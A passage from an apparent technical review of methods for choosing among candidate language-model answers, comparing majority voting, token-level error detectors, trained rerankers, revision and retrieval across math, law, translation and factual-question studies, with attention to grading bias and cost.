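A mathematical solution contains much of the information a selector needs to check it. TokenHD, the detector described earlier, estimates the probability that each token is wrong, and Min and colleagues also used it to choose between solutions. For each MATH-500 problem that GPT-4o-mini had first answered wrongly, they generated ten new solutions and tried three ways of turning the token scores into a score for the whole solution.

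| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 25.8% |
| Lowest average score over all tokens | 31.8% |
| Lowest average score over the worst 10% of tokens | 34.3% |
| Lowest score on any single token | 35.2% |
| Oracle selection | 56.4% |

The detector's best version closed 31% of the gap between the majority vote and the oracle. Every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number out of 236, which suggests that the sample had 236 problems. If so, the best version solved 22 more problems than the majority vote, but only two more than the version that used the worst 10% of tokens.

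The best version uses only the token least likely to be wrong, which is odd because even a badly flawed solution contains some harmless tokens. A longer solution has more chances to include a token with a very low error score, so this version may partly be selecting for length. The version that uses the worst tokens has a clearer rationale and did almost as well.

A real system has no labels showing which first answers are wrong. If it applied selection to every problem, it could also replace right answers with wrong ones, which this test does not count. Suppose a model answers 75% of problems correctly at first. Fixing 35.2% of the wrong answers would add 8.8 percentage points, but replacing 12% of the right answers with wrong ones would cancel that gain.

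### With nothing to check against

A system that has no sources for a recall question can still choose among candidate answers by vote. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether voting makes models more accurate on such questions. The abstract mentions five benchmarks, but the voting tests used four: 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 100 questions each from BoolQ (facts), Com2Sense (common sense) and a new set about events after the models' training data ended.

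Five open-weight models answered each question 25 times, which takes 25 times as much computation as answering once. The table shows the average accuracy of a single answer, followed by the accuracy of the majority vote, at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Future events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.3%, then 28.7% | 61.1%, then 61.0% | Not reported | 52.6%, then 53.8% |
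| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.1%, then 11.7% | 74.0%, then 79.9% | 62.5%, then 38.9% | 50.1%, then 49.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.7%, then 8.7% | 80.1%, then 80.0% | 65.0%, then 41.2% | 49.3%, then 45.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.2%, then 25.1% | 74.8%, then 77.0% | 51.7%, then 28.3% | 49.8%, then 50.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.4%, then 20.2% | 69.9%, then 69.9% | 75.6%, then 77.1% | 51.8%, then 52.1% |

Excluding Com2Sense, voting changed accuracy by −3.9 to +5.9 points, and the average change was almost exactly zero. The margin of error on 100 questions is roughly 8 to 10 points, which is too large to rule out a modest benefit for some models.

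The large drops on Com2Sense look like a scoring problem. GPT-OSS-20B's individual answers averaged 62.5% accuracy, but the vote among them scored only 38.9%. Even if the answers were unanimous whenever the vote was right, they would have to be right nearly 40% of the time when it was wrong. Votes that close would often change if repeated, but the most common answer changed between two temperatures in only 1.5% of Com2Sense cases.

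Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tried choosing the answer with the highest confidence, weighting votes by confidence, and weighting votes by how popular the models predicted each answer would be. None of these methods helped consistently. On Humanity's Last Exam, choosing the answer with the highest confidence lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 11.7% to 2.8%.

The last method, called Surprisingly Popular, can in principle find the truth when most voters are wrong. It picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. Suppose 80% of people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 95% to agree with them. The other 20% know that it is Harrisburg, but expect 80% to say Philadelphia. The average prediction for Philadelphia is

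0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%

The "surprisingly popular" method picks the answer that gets more votes than voters predicted. If 80% of voters name Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania but voters predicted a larger share, the method rejects Philadelphia. This works if a minority knows the answer and expects the majority to be wrong. The language models rarely formed such a minority, and the method did not help consistently. On Humanity's Last Exam, reversing the method's choices gave 80% accuracy.

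That benchmark is unusual because its makers kept questions that leading models had answered wrongly, so its yes-or-no questions tend to have an attractive wrong answer. The five models' combined vote was right on only 5.7% of the questions. Reversing that vote would give 94%, so the 80% reflects the choice of questions more than the method.

The models' errors were also correlated outside these benchmarks. When more than one model got a MATH question wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. In another test, the researchers showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than their individual preferences for certain letters would explain. Shared knowledge therefore cannot be the only reason models agree.

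Yes-or-no questions are unfavourable for voting in one respect, because all the wrong votes go to the same answer. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, the wrong answer gets 60% of the votes and wins. On an open question with four equally common wrong answers, each gets 15%, and the right answer wins. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe yes-or-no questions as the most favourable setting for voting, but their results may therefore understate how well voting works on open questions.

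Multiple-choice questions lie between these two cases. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 legal questions with four options each. The models had no internet access and answered each question once.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of the 15 models | 84.3% |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
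| Oracle selection | 98.4% |

In a study by Manrique and colleagues, majority voting was nearly 10 points more accurate than the average model and beat 11 of the 15 models. They nevertheless conclude that voting does not help because the models make the same mistakes. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Voting does help someone who does not know which model is best, although anyone with a few hundred labelled questions could find out and use that model alone.

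If 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time, so the oracle's score of 98.4% does not show that the models collectively know the answers or that a better selector could find them.

Both studies tested voting and simple rules based on the models' own confidence or predictions, so they do not settle what a trained ranker with evidence could do. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues list retrieved documents and trained verifiers among the things that could change their result.

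### Comparing the tasks

The next table puts the main results on a common scale, the percentage change in the number of errors.

| Task and study | Generator | Candidates | Selector | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy with selection | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, Dale and colleagues | Small translation model | 10 | Similarity to the source | 20% | 56% | −45% |
| Dialogue, Wan and colleagues | GPT2-small | 5 | Average token probability | 83.4% | 95.6% | −73% |
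| Factual questions, Salnikov and colleagues | T5-Large | From 200 beams | Trained ranker with graph | 24.0% | 39.0% | −20% |
| Factual questions, Salnikov and colleagues | Mistral 7B | From 200 beams | Trained ranker with graph | 46.6% | 51.5% | −9% |
| Mathematics, Min and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 10 | Trained token detector | 25.8% (majority vote) | 35.2% | −13% |
| Law, Manrique and colleagues | 15 models | 15 | Majority vote | 74.6% (average model) | 84.3% | −38% |
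| Law, Manrique and colleagues | 15 models | 15 | Majority vote | 90.5% (best model) | 84.3% | +65% |

Selection reduced errors most when the generator's input contained the necessary facts. A faithful translation or reply needs only the source, so generating a few more candidates often produces one. On factual questions, the generator has to recall the answer, and the right one may be missing from the candidates or look no better than the others. Gekhman et al. and Xi et al. found similarly small gains when they used probes to choose among recalled answers.

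Differences in baselines explain part of the pattern. The translation test started from mostly faulty sentences, and the mathematics test compared its detector with a majority vote rather than a single answer. In the law results, the same vote looks helpful against one baseline and harmful against another. The weakest generators also gained the most, and Salnikov and colleagues found that selection helped less as their generators improved.

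### How grading can exaggerate the benefit

A study exaggerates the benefit of selection if it uses the same metric to choose the answers and to grade them. Suppose ten translations are equally good, and a metric scores them with random errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be 7.7 points above the mean. A study that used this metric for both choosing and grading would report a gain of 7.7 points, even though the chosen translation is no better than the others.

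Dale and colleagues' automatic tests show that selectors can rank differently depending on the metric used to grade them. They graded translations of 600 sentences with several metrics, including COMET and XNLI, on which higher scores are better. COMET is related to the COMET-QE selector but also uses a reference translation. XNLI is an entailment model that they had also used as a selector.

| Selector | COMET grade | XNLI grade |
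|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | −0.01 | 85 |
| COMET-QE | −0.03 | 77 |
| XNLI | −0.07 | 88 |
| LASER (another measure of similarity) | −0.11 | 82 |
| ALTI | −0.14 | 80 |

XNLI ranked first when its choices were scored with XNLI itself, but third when they were scored with COMET. COMET-QE ranked second under COMET, a related metric, and last under XNLI. Dale and colleagues point out that XNLI has an unfair advantage when it is also the scoring metric. LaBSE's result is the most convincing because it did well under both metrics and with human judges.

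Blind spots shared by the selector and the grader can be less obvious when the two are separate models with similar training. In the dialogue study, the entailment model that measured agreement and the classifier that graded the replies were both versions of RoBERTa-Large, so they could have had this problem. Choosing by token probability avoids this overlap, and it gave larger gains than choosing by agreement in most of the tests. *Features as Rewards* has a similar weakness because Gemini supplied both the probes' training labels and the final grades.

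In the Colombian law study, one of the two judges scoring the written answers, GLM 5.2, was also one of the 15 models under test, so it graded its own answers. To reduce the risk of bias, the researchers averaged the two judges' scores and checked the ranking against blind grading by legal experts, which largely agreed with it.

Multiple-choice results can overstate how correct a model's written answers are. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right option 90.5% of the time, but its written answers scored 0.447 out of 1 for correctness. A selector that gets better at choosing among four options may not get better at choosing among long answers, where it has to judge many claims and citations at once.

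### Cost compared with the alternatives

The first few candidates usually bring most of the benefit. In the dialogue test with GPT2-small, choosing by probability among five replies added 12.2 points, and going from five replies to 20 added another 1.7. Translation quality was still rising at ten candidates, so the best number of candidates depends on the task.

A system can also save computation by choosing among candidates only when the first answer looks doubtful. In the method Dale and colleagues designed for this, a detector flags suspicious translations and the system generates alternatives only for those. Severe hallucinations are rare in translation, so most sentences would need only one attempt and a quick check.

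A better generator can improve accuracy more than a better selector. On Mintaka, Mistral's first choice was right 46.6% of the time, more than any selector achieved with T5-Large's answers. Mixtral, a larger model, was right 51.7% of the time without reranking, slightly more than Mistral with the knowledge graph. On the law questions, one call to Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the combined vote of 15 models. Each process that uses the graph also needs about 80 gigabytes of memory to hold Wikidata.

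Changing how a model generates its answer can work better than selecting among several answers. On FaithDial, T5-Base gave faithful replies 99.3% of the time with plain beam search, compared with 91.6% when choosing by probability among five ordinary samples. GPT2-small showed the reverse, so developers would need to test both methods on their own model.

Revising an answer is another alternative to sampling new ones. Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to three chances to correct its wrong solutions.

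| Help with the revision | Problems solved within three tries |
|---|---|
| Told only that the answer was wrong | 16.9% |
| Shown the detector's suspected errors | 19.9% |
| Shown the true errors | 20.3% |

The detector was almost as useful as knowing where the errors were, but most problems remained unsolved. Choosing among ten new solutions solved 35.2% of the problems, though with about three times as many attempts. The revision figures are generous because a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, and the researchers used the answer key to decide when to stop. When a model has started from a mistaken approach, a new attempt may help more than revising the old one.

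Training the generator to produce answers that the ranker prefers takes more computation at first but reduces sampling later, so it may be the better choice for a system that answers millions of questions. In GopherCite, reinforcement learning raised the score of a single answer about a third to a half as much as selection among 64 candidates raised the fine-tuned model's score. In *Features as Rewards*, selection accounted for little of the reduction in hallucinations.

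Retrieval can supply facts that a model would not produce however many answers it sampled. Web search roughly halved the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 on HALLUHARD, whereas choosing the better of two answers without search raised accuracy on SimpleQA by only one or two points. The two gains can't be compared exactly because the models and questions differ, but they are some reason to try retrieval first when a question depends on an obscure fact.

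The comparison with longer reasoning is the least certain, because none of the selection experiments in this section gave a single attempt as much computation as the whole pool. A fair test would compare ten solutions of 1,000 tokens each, plus the computation needed to rank them, with one solution of up to 10,000 tokens.

Longer reasoning seems most useful when the model repeats the same mistake across samples but has the information to correct it, as in the earlier example of counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The evidence that it helps with recall is weaker. The two models that Manrique and colleagues classed as reasoning models averaged 70.2% on the law questions, compared with 75.2% for the rest. Two models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the study classed the top scorer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as a general model even though it also reasons before it answers.
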